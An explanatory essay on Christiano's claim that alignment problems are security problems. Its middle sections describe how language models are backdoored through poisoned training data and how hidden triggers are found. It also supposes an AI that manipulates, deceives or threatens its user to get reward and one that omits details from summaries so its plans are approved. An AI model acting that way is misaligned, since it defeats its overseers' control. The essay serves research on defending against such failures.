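# Paul Christiano's "Security and AI Alignment": are alignment problems security problems?

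## What Christiano argued in 2016

In "Security and AI Alignment", an essay published on his blog in October 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that alignment problems and security problems are basically the same, and that most alignment failures will first appear when someone attacks an AI system. AI alignment aims to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. People who work on it worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal, perhaps because the designers specified the goal badly or because training instilled a slightly different goal from the one they intended. Computer security aims to stop people with hostile aims from making a system behave badly. The two fields can seem separate because a security failure normally involves an attacker, while an alignment failure can happen without one.

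Earlier in 2016, Christiano had himself treated alignment and security problems as separate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote that June, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and listed security as a different concern. Four months later he had dropped the separation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, described his new essay in one line as "the case for expecting most alignment problems to arise first as security problems" (*MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter*, 2016, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's copy).

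### Adversarial examples and the worst case

By 2016 machine learning had its own security problem. Researchers had learned to make adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Goodfellow (2017) gave a short history of them in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, a talk at a machine-learning conference. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed how to fool a spam filter. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues fooled neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues fooled classifiers of ImageNet photographs with changes too small for a person to see. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues found an attack that uses a single formula and takes little computation.

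The formula turns the machinery of training against the model. During training, a program works out for each of the model's internal weights which way to nudge it so that the error falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out for each pixel of the picture which way to nudge it so that the error rises, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

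Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, J the model's error and ε the size of the nudge. Each nudge has little effect on its own, but a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. If the model responds to them in a roughly linear way, 150,000 nudges that all push its score in the same direction add up to a large change. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its total effect grows only with the square root of the count, which here is about 390. Goodfellow attributed the vulnerability to neural networks being "too linear". In the best-known demonstration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda with about 58% confidence. After the attack the photograph looks the same, but the network labels it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence. Goodfellow pointed out that models often assign much higher confidence to adversarial examples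 than to ordinary pictures they classify correctly, so a designer cannot rely on low confidence to reveal an attack.

The panda classifier does well on average and very badly in the worst case. Average-case performance is how a system behaves on inputs drawn at random from those it normally receives, while worst-case performance is how it behaves on the most damaging input an adversary can find. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A developer who runs a million random tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). A billion random tests would still miss it more than a third of the time. But if the system's responses give any hint of which changes to an input make it perform worse, as the error does in the pixel attack, an attacker can follow those hints instead of testing at random. Once the attacker finds a bad input, they can reuse it as often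 as they like, so the one-in-a-billion figure no longer describes how often the system will fail.

### What the forum summary claims

Christiano posted a short summary of the essay on a forum for alignment researchers and invited disagreement. He wrote that he used to think of AI security as largely unrelated to AI control, and that he suspected some readers still did. He credited much of his change of view to "Ian at OpenAI", meaning Goodfellow.

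Christiano used "AI control" for what he later called "AI alignment." In Arbital's copy of *Scalable AI control*, another post from his blog, he defines AI control as the problem of making AI systems do what people want, as well as the systems can. Years later, in the discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he explained that he had meant getting an AI to try to do what you want, and that he switched terms in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger and MIRI. The vocabulary was still unsettled in 2016. Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, ranked his terms from broad to specific: safety covered the risks from AI in general, control meant ensuring that AI systems attempt to do the right thing, and "value alignment" meant building systems that share human preferences.

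Many researchers now use "control" differently. The textbook of CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, defines alignment as preventing an AI's preferences from diverging from ours, and control as dealing with the consequences if they do diverge, by monitoring the system, confining it or shutting it down. Christiano was claiming that getting an AI to try to do the right thing in the first place is a security problem. This is more surprising than the forum summary read with the textbook's meaning of "control", which would be almost trivial because guarding against a hostile AI is plainly a kind of security work.

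Christiano made this claim most bluntly in the summary, where he wrote that the set of security problems and the set of control problems are "basically the same". He argued that alignment researchers should describe their problems in the language of security, because security problems sound less exotic than stories about powerful machines with the wrong goals. He expected some suspicion that this was public relations, but denied that it was "a sleight of hand" because he thought the technical difficulties really would probably occur first in a security setting, and the best near-term analogies for alignment problems would probably be security problems.

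Christiano also argued that someone who has to borrow a frame of mind for alignment from a familiar field should probably borrow it from security. He tied this to the enthusiasm of MIRI and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a design has flaws and that an intelligent opponent will look for them, but he called his own version "a somewhat more literal analogy". Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives an example of what goes wrong without this habit. Programmers who invent their own encryption often come up with the same scheme, which combines the message over and over with one secret key. The result looks like gibberish to its inventor, but anyone who knows the standard techniques can easily break it.

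Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Security could be excellent training for alignment researchers even if the two sets of problems only overlapped. The forecast about timing could also be wrong even if the underlying weaknesses were identical, if for some reason the systems failed on their own before anyone attacked them.

### The argument

Christiano's case rests on two premises:

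1. An AI system that has to work in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that remain stable in the face of adversaries.
2. If a hard failure could arise naturally in an advanced AI system, an adversary will probably engineer it first.

From these he concludes that every alignment problem is a security problem and every security problem an alignment problem.

The demand for stable code and hardware is ordinary computer security, while the word "rewards" brings in machine learning. A reward is the score a system receives for its behavior during training, and the system learns to do whatever raises it. Someone who can tamper with the score can change what the system tries to do without changing its code. In *Scalable AI control* Christiano describes a simple design that shows how close the two fields are here. A user holds a button that delivers reward and presses it when the system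 has done a task well. This works while the system is weak. A more capable learner, which pursues the reward rather than the user's approval, is liable to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. An outsider who stole the button could train the system to do almost anything. The thief and the learner both target the same unprotected part of the design, and protecting it from one would help protect it from the other.

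The premise about timing draws on the difference between average-case and worst-case behavior. A natural failure happens only when the right circumstances arise by chance, but an adversary can create them. If a household robot would do something terrible when given a certain strange combination of instructions, its owners might never give it that combination, but someone who wanted the robot to misbehave would start looking for it right away. This reasoning assumes that attackers have access to the system, a motive, and some way of finding the bad input other than luck. Readers on the forum soon questioned the last assumption, with examples such as an AI that fails only when it sees a secret password.

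The two premises support the forecast better than they support the claim that the sets coincide. The idea that attackers will find a failure early concerns the order of events. For the sets to coincide, an outsider must be able to trigger every alignment failure, and every security hole must count as a case of the AI not doing what its operators want. The second condition is hard to accept without qualification. A thief who copies a company's model from a badly guarded server has breached the company's security, although the model may have behaved just as its operators wanted. Adversarial examples are also difficult to fit. If alignment is about what a system is trying to do, a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon seems incompetent rather than misaligned.

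Goodfellow answered this last difficulty by proposing to treat alignment as "learning and respecting human preferences". On that view, recognizing objects is a matter of human preferences about how to categorize images, so a fooled classifier has failed to learn what people want. It also follows that researchers had been working on alignment for decades without using the word. This notion of alignment is very broad, much broader than the one Christiano later settled on. The word "basically" in Christiano's forum summary allows for a few exceptions, such as stolen servers, but it is less clear whether it allows for every honest mistake.

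### Three kinds of attack

Christiano lists three things that hostile people are likely to try before any sufficiently powerful AI system does: producing adversarial outputs, exploiting misalignment and extracting information. The examples of attacks below are not his.

An adversarial output is one designed to cause its recipient to make a mistake. Spammers produce one when they reword an advertisement until the filter lets it through, as do fraudsters when they test hundreds of versions of a letter to see which gets people to pay. The corresponding alignment failure is an AI system whose work is optimized to pass inspection. Christiano gives a mild example in *Scalable AI control*: an AI that plans parties far better than its user can judge them, and is rewarded according to the user's verdict, will have to produce the plan that most impresses the user, even if a different plan would make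 for a better party. In each case something is searching for the judge's blind spot, though spammers began doing this decades before AI systems.

Exploiting misalignment means using a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its operator wants. Suppose that a company trains a purchasing agent to obtain the largest possible discounts. With honest suppliers the agent saves money, and the company has no reason to suspect that the agent's goal is wrong. Then a supplier doubles its list prices and offers 40% off. The agent accepts, and the company pays a fifth more than before. The agent's goal was wrong from the start, but it caused no loss until a supplier exploited it. Christiano made this argument in the discussion under the forum summary, after a reader objected that working out human values in detail has no counterpart in practical security. He replied that if an AI's values differ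 from people's in a way that matters, the harm will probably come in a situation that an adversary has set up. He conceded that this is not closely analogous to the security problems that cause trouble today.

An attack can be harder to notice when the attacker wants information. Imagine an assistant program that manages a politician's calendar and has instructions never to reveal private appointments. A journalist asks it for a meeting at nine, then ten, then eleven, every Tuesday for two months, each time offering to come to any address in the city. From the pattern of refusals and suggested alternatives, the journalist works out that the politician spends Tuesday mornings near a particular hospital. The assistant followed its instructions literally, but it didn't adequately understand what counts as revealing something, as its owner would have said at once if asked. An AI system with poor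 judgment about secrets could do the same damage during ordinary use, but a journalist who probes it deliberately will probably find the weakness sooner.

### Attackers and optimization

All three kinds of case begin with people who mean harm or at least want something they should not have, and Christiano's argument about timing depends on these human attackers. He also expects powerful AI systems eventually to try what attackers try first, so the essay leans toward the wider claim that any powerful optimization process will find and exploit every weakness in whatever it is applied to, even without ill will. A person could accept the argument about timing while doubting this wider claim.

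Later that October, Christiano stated the wider idea more directly in a post on security amplification, his term for making a system's bad inputs harder to find. He wrote that human judgment goes surprisingly wrong on many inputs, because of trickery, threats, faults in the software that collects the judgments, or the strangeness of the input. If we aggressively optimize something to win human approval, the search will probably "zoom in on the unreasonable part of the space". This can happen without an attacker, because the training process does the searching. An AI trained to imitate or please people also inherits their weak spots.

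Goodfellow went further in his 2017 talk, saying that maximizing a reward puts the components of a system in "exactly the same situation as adversarial attack". Suppose a model estimates whether people would call a picture an airplane, and a program searches for the picture with the highest estimate. Like an attacker, the program can find pictures that the model rates very highly but no person would call an airplane. If the model estimates human approval instead, the same search yields behavior that scores well but that nobody would approve of. Many alignment proposals rely on a helper, a second AI system that assists in training or checking the main one. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the main system is more likely to exploit its helper if the helper directly supplies the signal that the main system is trained to maximize, and less likely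 if the helper only inspects the main system and has no influence on its training.

Goodfellow drew a more limited conclusion than Christiano from the same facts. He said that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably needs to solve adversarial robustness first, which still treats the two as distinct problems. He also doubted that alignment was the only or the best route to safety, partly because people coexist and cooperate without being fully aligned. He thought the standard test, in which an attacker may change each pixel by a small fixed amount, was not the real problem. For alignment, he thought researchers should instead study the inputs that a reward-maximizing system would seek out.

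Christiano's practical advice was more modest. He thought it would help if alignment and security researchers better understood each other's goals and priorities, and he urged alignment researchers not to shy away from problems that sound like security. This advice addressed a difficulty he had described in *Scalable AI control*. Alignment researchers wanted problems they could already test, but the failures of existing systems did not seem serious, and engineers could largely patch them case by case. Invented analogies were not much better, since a solution might work in the analogy but fail in reality. Attacks on machine-learning systems, by contrast, were already happening and were hard to stop. If Christiano was right about the two sets of problems, a researcher working on these attacks would be working on alignment itself.

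## Do alignment failures appear first as security failures?

Christiano's forecast is most persuasive for failures that ordinary use would eventually produce. If a system with the one-in-a-billion failure described earlier handles a million requests a day, the first failure will take about 1,000 days, on average, to appear in ordinary use. An attacker with hints to follow could find it much sooner, and has a reason to begin on the day of release. The failure then happens while the system is still fairly weak and few people depend on it, so it does less harm than it would years later in a system that runs a power grid. The developers also get a real case to study.

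*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, a 2023 essay that discusses Christiano's forecast, cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the red teams a developer employs to attack a system before release never catch all the flaws that users find later. This fits the idea that outsiders find what insiders miss, although some of those users may have found flaws by accident. An early attack also serves as a warning only if people hear about it, and a thief who has found a way to make a trading system misbehave will keep quiet while the exploit is profitable.

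The last commenter under Christiano's forum summary agreed that many alignment problems would show up first as security problems, but didn't accept this as a general rule. They pointed out that an AI may hold a position no outsider has, that some bad inputs take too much computation to produce, and that the argument seems to depend on no single AI suddenly leaping ahead of everyone else.

### Passwords and hash collisions

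The commenter illustrates a privileged position with an AI that fails only when its input contains a certain password. The AI might have the password, but an outsider would have to guess it. A 64-bit password has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values, so trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 585 years. That speed is optimistic because every guess means running the AI. At a thousand guesses a second, the search could take about 585 million years.

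These figures hold only if a nearly correct password has no effect. Suppose instead that the AI behaved slightly oddly whenever the first eight bits were right, more oddly when the next eight were right too, and so on. An attacker could then work out the password eight bits at a time. With eight groups of 256 possible values each, the attacker would need at most 2,048 guesses.

A hash collision is hard to produce for another reason. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and a collision is two different files with the same code. For a well-designed function with 256-bit codes, finding one by trial takes around 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts. An attacker could know that an input containing a collision makes the AI fail and still be unable to produce one. The commenter could not think of a realistic security counterpart, and suggested that such an AI would in effect have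 a privileged position in choosing when it fails. It would behave well until somebody had the computing power to produce a collision, and by then it might be in charge of far more than during testing.

### Planting a trigger

The commenter considered whether an attacker could feed the AI data that would make it fail when it later saw a password. The commenter thought this would be hard to engineer but might be possible. It has since turned out to be quite easy. Slipping harmful examples into a model's training data is called poisoning, and a hidden trigger planted on purpose is called a backdoor.

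In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (internal weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary training documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The poisoning was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

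Poisoning with 250 documents worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

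The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Similar phrases rarely set off the backdoor, so someone trying to guess the trigger would have little indication that they were close. The team did not test whether backdoors planted during a model's initial training survive the safety training that developers normally add before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

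Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these replies, which contained numbers and no German words. The copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

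The explanation they propose is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, and training tends to attribute the German to the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example than one name. Nothing then shows up in conversation, where the task is absent. Clean lists rule the task out as the cause and leave the name. In a simple statistical model of this, the share L of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is:

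L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. The match with the experiment is not strong evidence for the formula, since the researchers picked the constants for illustration. The formula also can't explain why one of their models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

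Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The classifier then misread other digits with the patch as 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it did so in 60.5% of cases. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. The language-model experiments used only two small models and data the researchers had built themselves, and they did not test data poisoned from the start of training.

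These experiments show that outsiders can plant triggers, so the commenter was wrong to think this attack hard. But an attacker who plants a trigger already knows what it is, so this ability doesn't help anyone find a trigger that arose on its own. Attackers would have to find those triggers too if they are to reveal each failure early, as the forecast requires. The forecast is more plausible as a claim about kinds of failure, because researchers had described backdoors as a form of attack by 2017, years before anyone documented the unplanned triggers discussed next.

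### Triggers that nobody planted

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) tested three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning the model afterward on examples of good behavior, and inoculation prompting. An inoculation prompt openly asks for the bad behavior during training, so that the model will associate the behavior with the request and behave well without it. With all three remedies, the models could pass standard tests and still misbehave in contexts that resembled the harmful training data or the inoculation prompt, which means that developers' own safety measures can leave a hidden trigger in a model.

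Clarke and colleagues saw this too when they trained a model on examples of gaming a test, each with an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure was 15.7% with the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% with a normal one. They also suggest that a trigger could arise when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If the model that supplied the medical answers had a bad trait, the new model might show it only when the subject was medicine.

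Unplanned triggers like these are much easier to find than a random password. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model, so an attacker who got close could notice the increase and refine the prompt. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an experiment that trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. The model adopted the bad Terminator's goals when it was told that the year was 1984, the year the first film came out. An attacker who suspected a date trigger could try every year from 1900 to 2026 in 127 prompts. Christiano's forecast looks fairly plausible for this kind of trigger, although the researchers in these experiments knew where to look and a real attacker might not.

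### Searching for hidden triggers

Jane Street, a trading firm, ran something close to a direct test in February 2026. It planted backdoors in three language models and invited the public to find them. A participant, zxsimon, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that each model had 671 billion parameters, and that contestants received the complete weights, online access to the models and a much smaller model to practice on. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, according to the firm's post-contest update, which tushard cites in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three people fully identified the backdoor in one of the large models, but nobody did so for the other two.

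The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. There are 10¹⁵ strings of 15 digits, so random guessing was hopeless, but the backdoor was broader than Jane Street intended and often responded to just a mention of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, by another participant, reports that prompting failed on the large models and that inspecting the weights gave partial results. These contestants knew that each model had a trigger and had far more access than most attackers get. Their failure on two of the three large models counts against the idea that motivated outsiders will reliably find triggers, at least when someone has deliberately hidden them.

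People who can inspect a model's internals have better tools for finding hidden triggers. One scanner looks for poisoned examples that the model has memorized and ranks the phrases that recur in them as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Another method, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), can find phrases close in meaning to a trigger without setting it off. In a model that prints abuse after a marker containing the word "deployment", the method found "deploy" and "you are now deployed". It can't find such phrases for a random password, because no phrases are close to it in meaning.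 A company that keeps its weights secret can use these tools on its own model while outside attackers cannot, so the first warning of a hidden trigger may come from the company's own inspection.

### Sudden gains in capability

The commenter's third objection concerns a "fast local takeoff", in which one AI quickly becomes far more capable than anything else. The example was an AI that persuades its overseer, the person or system that judges its behavior, to do something harmful. According to Christiano, outsiders will try to manipulate the overseer first, and the defenses against them will also work against the AI. This is reasonable if the AI is only somewhat more persuasive than the best human fraudsters, but years of experience with fraudsters may not help much if the AI goes from clumsy to far more persuasive than any human within weeks.

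Christiano expects a more gradual course. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, he describes the dispute as one about how large an effect AI will have before growth becomes explosively fast. On the "slow takeoff" view, general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. Such systems would be in use almost everywhere and well worth attacking, and the attackers could use capable AI themselves. But a developer might use its newest system internally for months before outsiders could reach it, and during that time no outside attack would give warning of a failure.

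### Learning human values

A different commenter saw no counterpart to detailed human values in practical security, where people formulate a few general principles and then give up. The commenter worried that if researchers came to think of alignment as only the part that resembles security, they might neglect the rest. Christiano replied that adversaries would probably expose errors about values first. He also doubted that learning human values in detail was a critical problem. He thought it mattered more that AI systems work well while people keep effective control over what the systems do in the future.

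An AI could still misunderstand what effective control means. Suppose it thinks its owners have control as long as they approve every plan, and then writes summaries that leave out whatever might make them refuse. The owners would have little control even though they approved every plan. An outsider who learned how the AI chose what to leave out could get a harmful plan approved the same way, which is why Christiano expected failures of this kind to be security problems.

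The commenter accepted that effective control would deal with the immediate danger under three demanding conditions: the AI could disable misaligned AIs elsewhere, people could replace anything it was doing at any level of detail, and the humans in charge were so closely integrated with the AI that they did not slow it down. The commenter saw a tradeoff in giving an AI detailed values. They make the AI easier to control, because they protect the arrangement from manipulation by the AI, but the work of specifying them can wait if people can control the AI without them. The commenter doubted that people could. On this view, an AI strong enough to protect the world from other AIs would need a complete definition of its values from the start, even if it had to study the definition to learn the details. An attack that exposed a mistake in the definition would then help only if it came before the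 AI had reached that strength.

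## Can a system be defended against an adversary as capable as itself?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, told Christiano that he valued the security mindset but hoped alignment would not literally require a system to withstand adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that this depends on the adversary. A powerful enough adversary can always win, if only by breaking into the building that houses the computers, and he found it easy to believe that a much smarter program could always do something similar. He would be happy with a system that is safe against adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. He added that ordinary security holes are a problem because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

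Wei Dai did not see how this limit made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but a proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do, such as a maximum number of computing steps. "No smarter than the best available AI" is very hard to state that exactly. The other is to find and patch holes before the attacker finds them, but an attacker even slightly smarter than the defender will find holes that the defender missed.

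Christiano thought the "only live contender" was adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. He suggested using red teams to do the searching, in a loop like this:

1. The red team proposes an input that it expects to make the system do something catastrophic.
2. The system responds in a test, where its response has no real effect.
3. A human judge decides whether the response would have been a catastrophe.
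4. If so, the red team earns a reward, and the developers train the system to respond differently.
5. The red team attacks the retrained system.

Wei Dai objected that a red team finds only the kinds of flaw that its own abilities allow, and that an AI with the same computing power but different abilities might find others. He also worried that the judge could miss a catastrophe. Nobody has a formal definition of a catastrophe, so the red team has to learn from the judge what counts as one. Suppose the system proposes a software update for a bank, with a security hole too subtle for any human reviewer to notice. The judge approves the update, the red team gets no reward for provoking it, and the system never learns to avoid such holes.

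Christiano answered that he had nothing close to a solution, but that he did have a plausible approach.

### Security amplification

He set it out later that month in his post on security amplification, where he measured a system's security by how hard it is to find a bad input, one on which the system fails to do even roughly what people want. Developers start with a policy, a way of responding to inputs, that takes perhaps a second to run. The task is to use it over the course of a day to build a slower policy whose bad inputs are much harder to find. Developers then train a new, fast system to imitate the slow one, and repeat the process.

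Each round has to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 hours to find one. If every round doubles that figure, ten rounds raise it to 1,024,000 hours, or about 117 years of nonstop searching. If every round only adds 1,000 hours, ten rounds raise it to 11,000 hours, or about 15 months. A thousand computers searching in parallel could do 117 years of searching in six weeks, but each further round of doubling would require the attacker to use twice as many computers to finish in the same time. The first policy must already be fairly secure, because the method can't fix one that often fails on random inputs. Christiano thought human judgment was good enough to start with.

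Christiano wanted amplification to remove flaws without anyone discovering what they are, partly to provide security against adversaries smarter than the defenders. If this worked, Wei Dai's objection to patching would not apply to it.

For this he proposed meta-execution, in which many copies of the policy share the work and no copy sees the whole input. His main example is a policy that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy sees "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire", and each can answer questions about its own word. Other copies use the answers to work out what the sentence means. They might describe it as a statement that somebody lacks a certain property, where the property is doing a certain activity, and leave the name of the activity to the copy that knows it. Together, the copies can understand the sentence without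 any of them reading the whole phrase.

In a harder version of the example, the policy fails if it even thinks of the phrase. The copies don't know which words to avoid, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an outsider to force any particular odd phrase on them. Varying the wording would not help with a phrase as common as "one more". Christiano thought it fair to give up in that case, because the original policy was too insecure.

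A wrong but very persuasive argument is harder to handle, because the danger is not in any one word. The copies could check each step separately and then check a summary of how they reached their verdict. But an argument might still convince them when they read that summary, then a summary of that check, and so on without end. Christiano had trouble constructing a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that passed every check should be called a flaw.

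### The complexity threshold

In a later post Christiano made the idea more exact by giving every query, or question put to the system, a complexity:

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a person making up queries at random, by any sensible method, comes up with Q. A query that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Suppose a group can break any query into pieces that are each simpler than the simplest attack on a single member. Then every piece is safe, and an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one member. A group made up of such groups should be even harder to attack.

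The argument needs the pieces to be simpler than the whole. Christiano assumed that half the time the person makes up a query Q′ by thinking of a larger query and choosing one of its N pieces. It follows that

μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers all the larger queries Qᵢ that have Q′ as a piece. The question of when some event happened, for instance, could be part of asking whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. With 16 pieces to a query, the divisor is 32. If a piece could have come from 64 equally likely queries, it is more than 64/32, or two, times as probable as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. If it could have come from only eight, the formula guarantees nothing. Each piece therefore has to leave out at least five bits of information about the query it came from.

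Christiano also estimated how much testing is possible. Ten people who each wrote a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 2 million a year. He thought that by concentrating on likely attacks, they could find out whether 100 million random queries (10⁸, or about 27 bits) included an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on there being no attack among that many queries and quite unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but did not know where in between the danger began.

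The drawback is that the group loses any skill its members can't break into steps. Wei Dai's example was translation. People who know French well can't fully explain how they translate a sentence, so a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate it worse. After enough rounds, the group may know no French at all and have to look everything up in a dictionary. Another critic pointed out that the group as a whole could probably carry out any computation. A hostile input could then work like a computer program, which the group would run without any member noticing a problem. William Saunders, another alignment researcher, added that members who see so little might find such inputs harder to detect.

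Christiano conceded from the start that amplification removes only the flaws that come from the original human judgment. Flaws that come from the learning process or from limits on what a model can learn remain. He later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own. He had also told Wei Dai that the method does not use his initial assumption that the attacker isn't too powerful, so that assumption did not make the problem easier.

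### A test with injured characters

Researchers have tested adversarial training much more than security amplification. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, at Christiano's suggestion, and reported the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). One language model continued fan-fiction stories a sentence at a time. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any sentence that introduced a new physical injury. The team chose injuries to stand in for catastrophes because people can recognize an injury without special training. This makes the judge's job much easier than the one Wei Dai had worried about.

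The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, a language model paraphrased the successful ones, and finally the contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested wording changes. Before the attacks, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterward, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it.

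Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 passages with injuries both before and after. The team achieved this reliability by making the classifier very cautious, so it also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a story can go in many directions, and filtering might reduce quality more on a task with few good answers.

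The three rounds together doubled the attackers' time. Ten such doublings, starting from 13 minutes, would give about 220 hours, less than six weeks of full-time work for one person. The experiment provides no evidence that the doublings would continue. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. This supports Wei Dai's point that a red team finds the flaws that suit its abilities.

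In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Daniel Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He had hoped for a far lower failure rate. He partly blamed a definition of injury so broad that the classifier had to judge many ambiguous cases, and said researchers should define a catastrophe narrowly and train the model to avoid a wider range of behavior around it.

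### Superhuman Go programs

The classifier was a small model, and many of its mistakes probably came from a poor understanding of the text. But systems that are very good at their task can also have exploitable weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays the board game far better than any human, yet in 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against it. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting the program's failure to recognize when a ring-shaped group of stones is in danger, a mistake that people can easily learn to avoid.

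In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further against the retrained program, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had taken, and it won 92% of its games. A different adversary won 91% of its games by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings.

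They next ran nine rounds of attack and defense, much like Christiano's loop. The final program could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of their games. For the last defense, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

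Letting a program search more before each move sometimes helped. The adversary that won 81% of its games played against a program that visited 512 positions per move. When the program visited 4,096, the adversary won only 4%. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% against a program that visited 65,536. More search also increased the computing power needed to develop an attack, but only roughly in proportion. Training an adversary to beat a program that searched four times as much took slightly more than four times the computing power.

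These adversaries fell well within the limit that Christiano had proposed, since they were worse at Go than the programs they beat and took much less computing power to train. However, they could have the program's network evaluate as many positions as they liked, an advantage that the owner of a real system might be able to deny them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and suggested that a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. But in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them.

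### Language models in 2026

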